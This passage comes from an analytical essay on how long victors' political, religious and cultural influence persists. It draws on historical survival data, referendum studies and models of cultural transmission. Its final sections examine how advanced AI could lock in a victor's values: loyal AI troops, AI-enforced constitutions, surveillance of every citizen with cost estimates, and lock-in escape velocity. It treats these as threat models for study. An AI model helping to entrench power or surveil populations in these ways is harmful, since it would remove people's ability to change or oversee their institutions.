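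East Germany also shows that a victor can get what it wants without creating a democracy. Monten and Downes measured democracy, which many of the powers that overthrew foreign governments had no interest in, so the low success rate does not show how often victors got what they wanted. By their measure, a victor that installed a loyal dictator for thirty years would have failed. In Hungary, a Romanian invasion brought down the communist government in 1919, and Miklós Horthy then came to power and ruled undemocratically until 1944.

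However, imposed governments are often unstable and disloyal to the states that installed them. Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work* reports that more than 40% of states have a civil war within ten years of a foreign-imposed regime change. Some of those wars would have happened anyway, since unstable countries attract intervention. Downes and O'Rourke's *You Can't Always Get What You Want* presents evidence that imposing a regime damages relations between the two states more often than it improves them. One case study is the Congo, where Rwanda helped Laurent Kabila take power in 1997. He ordered Rwanda's troops out the next year, and the two sides went to war.

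### Waves of regimes after great-power victories

Victors have often promoted their own kind of government in many countries at once. John Owen's *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics* (2010) follows such efforts from 1510 to 2010. Seva Gunitsky's *Aftershocks* (2017) connects waves of regime change in the twentieth century to sudden shifts in power among the leading states.

Several of those waves were reversed within a lifetime. After the democracies won the First World War, parliamentary government spread across central and eastern Europe. It then collapsed in Poland and Lithuania in 1926, Yugoslavia in 1929, Germany in 1933, and Austria, Estonia and Latvia by the end of 1934. Czechoslovakia stayed democratic until Germany dismembered it in 1938–39, and Finland remained a democracy throughout. The regimes Germany set up during the Second World War fell with Germany. The Soviet-backed communist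 governments of Poland, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria lasted about forty years, and all lost their monopoly on power between early 1989 and early 1990. The democracies that the western Allies restored or created after 1945 have lasted much longer.

The six communist governments fell within months of one another because they had all relied on the same patron, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence. An imposed regime may look secure for decades because its patron is strong, then become fragile as soon as the patron changes its policy. A hazard rate calculated for Eastern Europe between 1950 and 1985 would have been close to zero and would not have predicted the collapse in 1989.

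### What happens after a near-tie

It is hard to tell how much of what followed a war was due to the victory itself. The winner may have been richer, better organised or more popular, and any of these could have shaped the country's future whoever won. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how close a war was, so they cannot easily find pairs of similar countries where comparable sides barely won in one and barely lost in the other.

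Votes have an exact margin, and when an election is close enough, the winning party is "quasi-randomly assigned" (Lee, Moretti and Butler 2002). A state in which 50.2% of voters approved a law should on average resemble one in which 49.8% did, apart from the result. If the two states still have different laws decades later, the vote is probably the reason. This method works like a border comparison, but it compares states on either side of the winning threshold instead of places on either side of a border.

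The economist Zach Freitas-Groff used this method to study how long the winning side's policy survives. For example, he wrote in 2023 that Oregon had an income tax and neighbouring Washington did not, apparently because of choices made nearly a century earlier. To see whether this was typical, he tracked more than 800 policies put to close state referendums since 1900. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), passing a referendum made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later.

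After a century, just under 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in force, but so were just under 40% of those that had barely failed, because supporters had got them adopted later. Counting only the policies that passed would therefore have roughly doubled the apparent effect of winning. This is the problem that Tarsney's nullifying events describe, and here it can be measured. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) studied similar second attempts by American municipalities that had lost votes on land preservation. The municipalities did not systematically change their proposals, though voters seemed to respond well when proposals did change.

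The effect of winning also faded more slowly over time. Half of it had gone after about fifty years, but over the next fifty it fell only from about 50 points to about 40. At that later pace, its half-life would be roughly 150 years. The states' dates of formation and collapse show no such slowing, so these policies are the best evidence in either group that an influence can become less likely to end the longer it lasts.

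Freitas-Groff found that the policies lasted mainly because people stopped paying attention to them. He found no evidence that voters came to like a policy once they had it. Important and expensive policies persisted about as well as minor ones, but those likely to attract more interest after the vote persisted somewhat less.

After a war, public inattention may undo a policy rather than preserve it. A tax law stays in force when voters lose interest, because officials go on collecting the tax. Black voting rights in the South after the Civil War needed repeated federal action to protect them, and when Northern voters lost interest, the opponents of those rights won. The losers of a referendum also usually accept the result and remain free to campaign again, whereas a defeated army may do neither. The study is therefore strong evidence about ordinary laws in a stable constitutional system,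 but much weaker evidence about conquest.

### The measurements compared

The percentages for empires in this table come from the fitted curves, not from direct counts.

| Outcome | Cases | Survival after 100 years | Longer-run pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reign of a Chinese emperor (Haywood and colleagues) | Emperors from 221 BC to 1911 | None | Half end within 10 years |
| Empire (Arbesman) | 41 empires, 3000 BC to AD 600 | 63% | 1% reach 1,000 years |
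| Empire (Ciliberti) | 168 empires over 5,000 years | 71% | 3.5% reach 1,000 years |
| Premodern state (Scheffer and colleagues) | 324 states, 2000 BC to AD 1800 | No comparable figure | Risk rises for about 200 years, then levels off |
| Democracy after a foreign power changes the regime (Monten and Downes) | 70 cases in the twentieth century | No comparable figure | Rare without favourable conditions |
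| Policy that narrowly passed (Freitas-Groff) | Part of a sample of over 800 US state policies since 1900 | Just under 80%, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed | Effect fades more slowly after the first decades |

No past victor ruled the whole world, so every victor in the table had rivals. Even the British Empire, the largest in history, held only about a quarter of the world's land. Every empire in the table had neighbours that could invade it, shelter its rebels or offer its subjects a different way to live. The measured hazards include those dangers, and we can't tell from the dates alone how much of the risk would have remained without them.

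Simulations can separate the causes, but they have to assume how states work. In the model in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, a state eventually collapses from within when its population and its elite outgrow the positions available. About 30% of the simulated states ended that way, and rivals annexed the rest. If real empires faced the same mix of risks, and removing every rival left the internal risk unchanged, an average lifespan of 220 years would become about 730. But the largest simulated empires, which had the fewest rivals able to invade them, all collapsed from within.

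## What lasted, what faded and why

Few states last more than three or four centuries, but some of what they impose lasts longer. Bern ruled Vaud for 262 years, and more than two centuries after it lost the territory, many people there are still Protestant. The table compares nine cases, counting years from the victory or, for Han China and Peru, from the start of the policy.

| Case | What the victor imposed, and how | After about 50 years | After about 200 years | After about 500 years | Did the victor want what remained? |
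|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han China, from about 136 BC | Confucian learning, through government posts | Confucians begin to gain high office | Official learning of the empire | Empire gone; courts keep the classics while Buddhism spreads | Mostly, though the doctrine changed |
| Arab conquests, from the 630s | Muslim rule, with a tax on non-Muslims and laws on apostasy and marriage | Arabs rule mostly non-Muslim subjects | Caliphs losing provinces; conversion under way | Muslim majorities in much of the region | The religion, yes |
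| Spain in Mexico, 1521 | Spanish rule and Catholicism, through officials and missionaries | Spanish rule; mass baptisms | Spanish rule; largely Catholic | Independent; mostly Catholic and Spanish-speaking | The religion, yes |
| Bern in Vaud, 1536 | Reformed worship, by order of the magistrates | Protestant, under Bern | Protestant, under Bern | Bern's rule gone; about 40% Protestant in 2000 | The religion, yes; voting habits, no |
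| Spain's mita in Peru, 1573 | Forced labour, through quotas on villages | In force | In force | Abolished in 1812; districts still poorer in the early 2000s | No |
| Union victory, 1865 | Abolition and votes for Black men, through the army and the Constitution | Slavery gone; few Black voters in the South | Both rights in law after 160 years | Too recent | Yes, after a long reversal |
| Western Allies in West Germany, 1945 | Democracy, through occupation, aid and alliance | In force | Too recent | Too recent | Yes |
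| Soviet Union in East Germany, 1945 | Communism, through the party, schools and Soviet troops | State gone; people want more from government | Too recent | Too recent | Very little of it |
| Chinese Communists, 1949 | Party rule and collective farming, through the state and mass campaigns | Party in power; farms and markets largely private | Too recent | Too recent | Party rule, yes; the economy, no |

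Most of these cases are well known because something lasted, so the table can suggest what kinds of things survive but not how often they do.

### Whether religion, language, borders and property last longest

Islam, Catholicism and Reformed Protestantism all outlasted the governments that brought them, but part of the contrast comes from judging governments by a stricter standard than beliefs. We usually say that a government has ended when its ruling family or constitution goes, yet we say that Catholicism has survived although the Church reversed its teaching on religious freedom. By the looser standard, China's system of appointed officials lasted more than two thousand years, while the version of Confucianism required in its examinations lasted less than six hundred by the stricter one.

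Conquerors have also failed to change people's religion. English and later British governments controlled Ireland for more than three centuries, and in the eighteenth century they barred Catholics from Parliament and from buying land. Most Irish people stayed Catholic, but by 1900 most had given up Irish for English, which helped them find work and emigrate. In Iran, most people adopted the Arab conquerors' religion but went on speaking Persian.

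A victor's language may spread faster after the victor leaves. By most estimates, the majority of Mexicans still spoke an indigenous language when Spanish rule ended in 1821. The governments of independent Mexico, through their schools and roads, did more to make Spanish nearly universal than Spain had.

Borders last when the states on both sides are afraid to dispute them. In 1964 Africa's newly independent governments agreed to keep their colonial borders, and few have changed since. The border between the two German states depended on Soviet power and disappeared after about forty years.

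Property is the weakest of the four. The families of Chinese landlords and Southern slaveholders lost their property, and what they later recovered came through upbringing and relatives.

A better generalisation is that what victors introduce lasts when many people have their own reasons to keep it going. Parents want their children to share their faith, and traders want to speak the language of the market. Black voting rights in the South, by contrast, needed protection against people who gained by violating them. This rule fits the cases, but it was easy to find once the outcomes were known. It would be more convincing if someone had used it to predict an outcome correctly.

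### How families and neighbours pass on beliefs

*The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) models how beliefs survive without a state to enforce them. In the model, a share q of the population has trait a, such as the victor's religion, and everyone else has trait b. Each family has one parent and one child. A parent with trait a succeeds in teaching it at home with probability d_a. If that fails, the child copies a random member of the population, who has trait a with probability q.

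The child of a parent with trait a therefore ends up with it with probability d_a + (1 − d_a)q. For the child of a parent with trait b, the probability is (1 − d_b)q. Weighting these by the two groups' shares gives the change over one generation:

change in q = q(1 − q)(d_a − d_b)

Children who copy society at large leave each group's share of the population unchanged on average, so the shares shift only if one group teaches its children at home more effectively than the other. They shift fastest when the population is evenly divided, because then each group has many children who could join the other.

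Bisin and Verdier assume that parents have "imperfect empathy": they care about their children but judge the children's choices by their own values. A devout parent will teach the faith even if a different one would make the child richer. An unprofitable trait can therefore survive in their model, whereas the most profitable trait eventually takes over in models where traits spread only through material success.

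The outcome depends on how parents' efforts to pass on their belief change as it becomes more common. If most neighbours share the belief, parents can leave much of the teaching to them, while parents in a small minority cannot. Bisin and Verdier call this cultural substitution. They prove that if both groups behave this way, and stop teaching at home once everyone agrees with them, neither belief disappears. The population moves towards the same mixture whatever mixture it started from.

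For example, suppose the victor's families always pass on their religion at home to 50% of their children, and other families pass on theirs to 30%. The victor's religion then grows from 10% of the population to half in 12 generations and to 90% in 22, which is about 550 years. Now suppose instead that parents make less effort as their belief spreads, so the success rates are d_a = 0.8(1 − q) for the victor's families and d_b = 0.4q for the others, where q is the share of the population that holds the victor's religion. The victor's religion then grows faster at first but stops at two-thirds of the population.

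| Share with the victor's religion | Change in one generation, fixed effort | Change in one generation, effort falls as the belief spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.8 points | +6.1 points |
| 50% | +5.0 points | +5.0 points |
| 67% | +4.4 points | none |
| 90% | +1.8 points | −2.5 points |

The result reverses if parents teach more successfully where their belief is already common, perhaps because they need a congregation or a school. With d_a = 0.8q and d_b = 0.4(1 − q), the victor's religion takes over if it starts with more than a third of the population and dies out if it starts with less.

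Cultural substitution makes it hard for a victor to eliminate the last believers in an old faith. Once the new faith dominates, majority families hardly teach it at home, so a minority that teaches its own faith even a little can hold on. Persecution may make the minority teach more. In *What Explains Cultural Transmission across Generations?*, the political scientist Volha Charnysh describes how many Spanish Jews behaved as Christians in public during the Inquisition but practised Judaism within their families. She also cites Vicky Fouka's research, which found that German Americans became more likely to marry each other and give their children German names in states that barred German from schools after the First World War. Spain's rulers avoided this problem with the descendants of Muslim converts by expelling whole families.

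Neighbours matter as well as parents. After 1945, Poland resettled people from territory it had lost to Ukraine in villages it had taken from Germany. The process was so disorganised that chance largely determined whether a family lived mainly among people from its old region. Charnysh and Leonid Peisakhin found that descendants of families who did are now more religious and patriotic, and more likely to vote, than descendants of families who did not. So the families in the minority had not fully made up for the neighbours they lacked. This fits both versions of the model, because even in the example with substitution, a child raised in the victor's religion keeps it 75% of the time when 10% of the population shares it and 91% when 90% does.

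Families alone would struggle to preserve a difference for centuries. Noam Lupu and Leonid Peisakhin surveyed three generations of 300 families of Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin had deported in 1944. Attitudes such as attachment to the group and fear of threats to it had correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 within families. If the only link were a correlation of 0.4 between parent and child, it would fall to 0.16 over two generations and 0.01 over five. Errors in survey answers make the link look weaker than it is, but a community probably helped sustain any belief that has lasted for twenty generations.

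Some beliefs also change more easily than others. Charnysh reports a study of four generations of American immigrants in which trust and attitudes to cooperation converged with those of other Americans faster than religious values, politics and sexual morals did. The proposed reason is that people who misjudge how far to trust their neighbours suffer for it every day, while their religion matters more to their relatives. This is consistent with the finding that distrust lasted in parts of Africa after the slave trade, because people whose neighbours are all suspicious lack the reason to become more trusting that immigrants among trusting neighbours have.

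### Stable environments and respect for tradition

Giuliano and Nunn (2021) argue in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* that some societies keep their customs longer than others because tradition is more useful where conditions change little. In their model, people either copy the previous generation or work out what is best now, which takes effort. We can calculate how many people should follow tradition if the right choice adds 1 to a person's payoff, the wrong one subtracts 1, and the effort of working it out subtracts 0.5. If each generation has a 10% chance of a shock that makes either choice equally likely to be right, 89% of people follow tradition. The share falls to 57% if the chance is 30%, and to zero if it is 50%.

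To test this, they used temperatures that climate scientists reconstructed from tree rings, ice cores and similar evidence. They divided the years from 500 to 1900 into 70 generations of 20 years and measured how much average temperature varied between generations in each part of the world. They then matched people today to the places where their ancestors lived.

People whose ancestors lived in less stable climates said that tradition mattered less to them. Across 74 countries, a one-standard-deviation increase in climatic instability was associated with a score 0.20 points lower on a six-point scale. Among people of different ethnic groups in the same country, the difference was only about 0.08 points. This suggests that other differences between countries account for part of the 0.20-point difference.

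Customs also lasted longer in countries where people's ancestors had lived in stable climates. Where those climates were most stable, a country with 10 percentage points more women in the labour force than another in 1970 still had about 6.6 points more in 2012, but where they were least stable, the 1970 figure did not predict the 2012 one. Polygamy and cousin marriage showed the same pattern.

Giuliano and Nunn ran a stronger test on the children of immigrants to the United States, because they could compare people who lived in the same city. For each additional standard deviation of climatic instability in their mother's country of origin, married women were 4.4 percentage points less likely to have a husband with roots there. On average, 32% had such a husband. The effect was weaker for men.

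These individual-level results are disputed. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, compared the article's descriptions of its methods with its code and found major discrepancies. When they changed the code to match the text, the effect of climate was almost always smaller and no longer statistically significant. The journal version (2026) says more cautiously that the corrected code reveals "a more nuanced relationship".

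In their reply, *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"* (2024), Giuliano and Nunn maintain that their published tables are correct and that the argument is mostly about whom to include. One disagreement is over Americans outside metropolitan areas, whom Giuliano and Nunn had treated as living in a single kind of place and their critics wanted to leave out. When Giuliano and Nunn separated rural areas by state, the result for married women hardly changed. But when they left rural people out of an analysis of which Native Americans still spoke their ancestral language, most of the estimates in one table became much weaker. In one comparison this removed nearly three-quarters of the sample, so the weaker result may reflect a lack of data.

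The replication does not cover the comparisons between countries, but those are the easiest to confuse with the effects of wealth or geography. For now, the idea that stability preserves tradition is plausible, with moderate evidence from marriage and weaker evidence elsewhere. If it is right, the same conquest would have longer-lasting effects in a society where grandchildren live much as their grandparents did.

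### Whether the world's values are converging

Industrialisation has changed how people live far more than temperature did between 500 and 1900, so it might be erasing what earlier victors left behind and giving everyone similar values. Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, tested this with three rounds of the World Values Survey, which covered 65 societies and 75% of the world's people. They compared countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. *Exploring the Unknown*, a follow-up, found the same two scales after the survey added 23 countries.

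Inglehart and Baker found that economic development was associated with more secular, tolerant and trusting values. But countries with a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or Communist past still differed in ways that development did not explain. Conquerors and princes had drawn many of the boundaries between these groups of countries. Religious groups within a country differed much less in their values than countries did. Inglehart and Baker concluded that schools and mass media now pass on values that churches may have established.

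The surveys covered less than twenty years, so they could show that the old cultural zones still differed but not how quickly the differences were shrinking. Countries in the same zone are also often neighbours with similar economies, and 65 societies are too few to separate the influence of the zone from that of location and economy.

*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) used the surveys from 1981 to 2022, with 406,185 people in 76 countries. It put the answers to 40 questions on a common scale and measured how far apart the countries' averages were. The gap grew on 27 of the questions, including by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. In the first surveys of Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis considered obedience an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, 18%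 of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

Jackson and Medvedev found the same divergence among 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, so the countries that joined the survey over time don't fully explain it. But the 40 questions are less independent than they look. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *World Value Drift* that a single underlying factor accounted for 65% of the variation. On the seven questions that diverged most, the spread grew mainly in the earlier surveys and then levelled off.

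Both studies could be right about the period each covers, since countries can move in the same direction at different speeds. Suppose every country's acceptance of divorce eventually rises from 20% to 80%, but rich countries complete the change before poor ones begin it. The gap between them grows from nothing to 60 points, then returns to nothing. A survey that stopped halfway would find only divergence. *Cultures and Persons* reports that values favouring individual freedom over obedience rose in almost all the nations sampled, and fastest in advanced economies. But Jackson and Medvedev found almost no change in the average for Asia or Africa on the questions that diverged most, and Pakistan moved away from Australia on obedience. We can't tell from forty years of surveys whether these countries will make the same change later or are changing in a different direction.

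In the three decades after the Cold War, values became more alike among countries in the same region but moved further apart between the high-income West and the rest of the world. Jackson and Medvedev recall that some theorists had expected the end of the Cold War to spread the winners' liberal values around the world, and the evidence counts against that prediction.

### Effects that disappear and return

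A difference that researchers can no longer measure may still come back. Broadstreet reports that in parts of Greece where German troops had massacred civilians during the Second World War, people bought German cars as readily as other Greeks did until the debt crisis that began in 2009. When Germany insisted on austerity, sales of German cars fell more sharply there than elsewhere in Greece. Similarly, places in Germany that had voted heavily for the Nazis in 1933 gave unusually strong support to the AfD only after the party turned from economic conservatism to nationalism.

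These findings make influence hard to describe with a half-life, because an influence that fades and revives has no single rate of decay. The possibility of revival also gives researchers more chances to find an effect by luck, though the Greek study is more persuasive than most because the crisis was a clear reason for the old hostility to return at that moment.

### What ended earlier victors' influence

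Foreign rivals can end a victor's institutions without conquering the country. A China with no rivals would have had much less reason to abolish its civil service examinations. Rulers also die, and they cannot control what their successors want. Mao's successors dismantled his communes. The Qin dynasty had defeated every rival state, but its own subjects revolted soon after the First Emperor died.

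New technology and wealth can remove people's reasons for upholding an old order, as tractors seem to have done in the cotton districts of the American South. Sometimes the victor stays strong but loses the will to enforce its rules, as the United States did after Reconstruction. A victor's influence can also end because others reach the same result by other means, which is how former British colonies lost part of their democratic advantage.

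These causes often act together, so we can't say how much each contributed. East Germany's government faced protests, a richer rival next door and the loss of Soviet support at the same time. If the causes were independent, removing only one would not help a victor much. For example, if five causes each added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk that an institution ends, its expected lifespan would be 200 years. Removing one cause would raise that to 250 years, and removing four would raise it to 1,000.

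## Which historical causes of change advanced AI could remove

Supporters of the case for lock-in think advanced AI could remove most of the causes that ended earlier victors' influence, perhaps within a few decades.

The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2005) asked whether the main totalitarian states had been short-lived because of something inherent in such states or by luck. If it was luck, later dictators could learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

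A measured rate of decay applies only while the conditions behind it last. Half of Chinese emperors' reigns ended within ten years, but that figure would be useless for predicting the reign of an emperor who did not age and needed no guards. He might still reign only briefly. This argument makes history weaker evidence against permanence, but a case for permanence still has to go through the causes of change and show that AI could deal with each.

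Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, examines whether advanced AI could remove four causes that have destabilised governments: foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological and social change, and internal rebellion. They do not claim that the list is complete. They assume AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, but not superintelligence. In their main scenario, one institution already has uncontested military and economic power, so their argument starts after the victory.

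### Foreign intervention

Outsiders can end a state by invading it, as the Spanish and their native allies did to the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. They can also change it without fighting. Japan had almost given up firearms during its isolation but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier.

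A world government would have no outsiders. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that one would be feasible if a large enough part of the world wanted it. They add that the technology to run one is recent, so the lack of one so far is weak evidence about the future.

Victory itself would remove competition between societies as a cause of change, and AI would matter mainly by making the victory complete. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky regards this competition as the source of change that technology is least likely to eliminate, but he suggests three ways it might end. A few months' lead in automating research could be worth several centuries of scientific progress, the great powers could agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space could prove easier to defend than to attack.

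Removing rivals would not be enough by itself, since many of the simulated empires described earlier collapsed from within.

### Ageing and death

When a ruler dies, the successor may want something different. *AGI and Lock-in* reports Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping turned China towards markets after Mao died. *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* includes one explanation, which is that a dictator gets rid of everyone nearly as ruthless as he is, so only milder people are left to succeed him. North Korea may be an exception because a ruling family can choose an equally brutal heir.

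Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, estimated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, a figure cited by Finnveden and colleagues. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, that he had used databases of political leaders to work out how age affects the chance of losing power, then modelled a world in which leaders did not age. With ageing, authoritarian rulers lasted about 12 years or more on average. Their risk of losing power is high at first, falls as they eliminate competitors, and then slowly rises again. Relatively few die of natural causes while in office, and most lose power to the people around them. If the risk is constant over time, an increase in the average from 12 years to 16 implies that ageing accounts for only a quarter of the risk of losing power.

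Caplan thinks immortality would have made much more difference in Stalin's case. Wiblin and Harris report that Caplan gave Stalin an 80% chance of still ruling Russia in 2018 if Stalin's efforts to extend his life had succeeded. Stalin died in 1953, so this implies a risk of losing power of about one in 290 per year. An average reign of 16 years implies a yearly risk of one in 16, which would have given him less than a 2% chance of lasting those 65 years. The average probably overstates the risk for Stalin, who had already survived the dangerous early years, but Caplan's figure is a guess about one man.

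The average also hides the cases that matter most for lock-in, since a single ruler who lasted ten thousand years would be enough to cause it. Ageing may matter more now than it used to. Nyrup, of the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55.

Sandberg estimated how long rulers keep power, while Caplan explained why policy changes after they lose it. A palace coup also brings a succession, so if Sandberg is right, a victor who wanted to avoid successions would need to worry more about coups by his generals than about old age.

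AGI could speed up medical research enough to stop people ageing. AI systems could also rule in people's place, and with copies in many locations they would survive accidents and assassinations. MacAskill imagines that in the 1950s Stalin uploads his mind, or trains a close imitation of it, and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. This might reduce the threat from disloyal colleagues, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of a human mind could still come into conflict, because each would pursue its own happiness.

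Caplan noticed that succession and foreign influence are connected. He explained in Econlib that a totalitarian state with freer rivals has to expose its future leaders to outside influences, which demoralise them, or fall dangerously behind. Without rivals, it could bring up its leaders in isolation. A victor who removed one cause of change might therefore weaken another. Caplan concluded that the great political danger was movement towards world government, and the great technological danger was anything that helped to solve the problem of succession.

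### Technological and social change

New technology can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and it probably made people more willing to accept hierarchy. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end at technological maturity, when all major technologies have been invented, but that could be a long way off.

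Finnveden and colleagues think new technology could stop causing political upheaval even while invention continues. New technology tends to overturn an old order when competing groups are matched closely enough for a small advantage to matter. If one coalition is already dominant and has as many loyal AI workers as it wants, no invention is likely to help a powerless group overtake it.

This is a good response to the example of the printing press but a weaker one to that of the tractor. In the American South, white hostility seems to have faded faster where machines replaced Black farm workers. No rival group had taken power there, but the landowners needed the old order less. A dominant coalition could lose interest in its own rules in the same way. Finnveden and colleagues expect well-aligned AI to be less vulnerable to this than people are, because it could adopt whatever methods worked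 without changing its goals.

### Internal rebellion

Rebellions succeed either because a regime's own supporters, such as the army, launch a coup or decline to stop one, or because rebels win despite those supporters' resistance. A government whose AI soldiers and officials shared its goals would not face the first danger. Sandberg's account of how dictators fall suggests that this would be a larger change than ending ageing. East Germany's rulers depended on Soviet troops and fell within weeks when those troops stayed in their barracks. Automated troops loyal to the East German government would have acted regardless of what Gorbachev decided.

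To prevent the second kind, a government could assign an AI to watch every citizen. In 2022, according to *AGI and Lock-in*, renting hardware with probably at least the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Watching one person around the clock would therefore have cost about $88,000 a year, which no country could have paid for its whole population. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At the slowest of those rates, the annual cost would drop to about $2,400 after twenty years and $400 after thirty.

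Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. It could still let people change its policies by voting. They are least sure about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage if power is highly centralised.

### Constitutions that AI enforces

MacAskill describes how a victor could use AGI to preserve a constitution. The victor trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. Either that AGI runs the country, or every military and police AI obeys the constitution and consults the AGI in disputes. The victor stores copies of the original AGI in several places. As the working systems learn and change, the victor can reload a copy to check that they are still faithful to the constitution.

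Storing the original accurately is the easy part. If three computers each have a one in a thousand chance of corrupting a piece of data, and the institution accepts the majority version, the chance of an error is about three in a million. With five computers, it is about one in a hundred million. This works only if the errors are independent, so the copies have to be far enough apart that one earthquake cannot destroy them all.

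Changes in interpretation would be harder for advanced AI to remove. MacAskill compares reloading the original AGI to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of relying on the Supreme Court. But in 1791, less than four years after both men signed the Constitution, they disagreed about whether it allowed Congress to charter a national bank. Madison thought it did not, yet in 1816, as president, he signed a law that chartered one. A reloaded Madison from 1791 might have struck that law down, and it is not obvious which Madison understood the Constitution better.

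Finnveden and colleagues recognise that learning and drift can be hard to tell apart, so they suggest giving several copies of the original AI the same facts and arguments in different orders and treating disagreement among them as a warning. Copies that know less could also question copies that know more. If an argument still reliably led the AIs to reject their founding values, a cautious institution could train simpler systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from them. At the extreme, it could ban philosophy or halt technological progress. Halting progress would leave few new situations to interpret, but doing so too early might prevent the civilisation from ever leaving Earth.

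Lock-in might not require a single victor. Two countries could agree to build all their military and police AIs to enforce a treaty between them, provided each could inspect the other's systems. The treaty could then bind later governments that wanted to break it.

MacAskill thinks AI could make an old victory permanent. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and bases AGI-enforced institutions on the liberal ideas in its Constitution, the American founders will have steered the distant future in a direction they would have preferred.

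The example shows that an influence can become permanent if it lasts until someone is able to make it so. But later people would deserve much of the credit. The founders' constitution protected slavery, and it promised equal protection of the laws only after the Union won the Civil War. An AI would enforce whichever version of the constitution its builders chose. MacAskill calls this effect predictable, but nobody in 1787 could have predicted it.

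### Designed successors, self-modification and space

Parents pass on their values imperfectly. Even if everyone started with the same belief and 99% of believers' children kept it in each generation, only about 4 in 100,000 people would still hold it after a thousand generations. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and he thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. Values could then pass between generations without loss. A dictator who had designed his citizens to support him would not have to watch them.

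This could happen without a dictator. If moral progress depends on young people forming their own views, a well-meaning society that designed its children to share its values might end that progress by accident.

People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt, or a party loyalist could choose never to stop supporting the party. Some preferences would be self-preserving, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher and to keep that wish. Such changes matter most if the people who make them also stay in power for a very long time.

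MacAskill's other main addition concerns defence. Castles and trenches once gave defenders an advantage, but attackers eventually found ways to overcome it. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, and remain so when technology stops advancing, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely. Allocating star systems by "finders keepers" would favour the most powerful groups at the time, and auctioning them would favour the richest. Settlement could come early, because sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies would, by MacAskill's estimate, take only minutes or hours of the sun's total output.

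Strong defences would protect their owners from conquest but would not stop them from changing their minds. Defence-dominance therefore preserves a distribution of power, but the owners would need one of the other mechanisms to preserve their values.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A victor would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for only ten years. They use those years to secure the next 20, those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

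If each period is twice as long as the one before, the first 20 periods cover about 10 million years. The chance of surviving them all depends on how the risk changes. The last row of the table shows an ordinary ancient empire with an average lifespan of 220 years.

| Risk of losing power | Survives 310 years (5 periods) | Survives about 10,000 years (10 periods) | Survives about 10 million years (20 periods) |
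|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in the first period, then halving each period | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| 5% in every period | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 20% in every period | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| Constant yearly risk, as for ancient empires | 24% | effectively zero | effectively zero |

A 5% risk in the first ten years is similar to the ancient empire's, which was about 4%. After that, an empire with a constant yearly risk faces more total risk over a longer period, but the victor in the second row has to survive the next 20 years with no more risk than it faced in the first ten. By the twentieth period, which lasts over five million years, its yearly risk must have fallen from about one in 200 to one in 100 million. In the top row, it must have fallen to about one in 55 trillion.

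In the second row, the hazard is inversely proportional to age, as in Gott's rule, but with a constant of about 0.07 instead of 1. Under Gott's rule, the victor would face a 50% risk in every period and have about one chance in a million of surviving all 20. The closest historical parallel is the narrow referendum victory, whose effect faded more slowly after the first decades, but nothing in the record shows the hazard falling as much as escape velocity requires.

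Natural disasters show how demanding these numbers are. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Ord's estimate that they have about a one in 10,000 chance this century of causing human extinction or a collapse without recovery. That is one in a million per year, a hundred times too high for the twentieth period even if nothing else could go wrong. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AI civilisation would be much hardier than humanity. The main global danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes is dust that blocks sunlight and kills crops, and AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared.

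### Whether AI systems would keep their goals

Advanced AI could remove these causes of change only if AI systems adopted the victor's goals and kept them. Developers cannot yet guarantee that AI systems will adopt those goals, let alone keep them. Finnveden and colleagues wrote in 2023 that people knew less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling one another. Nobody had solved the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend.

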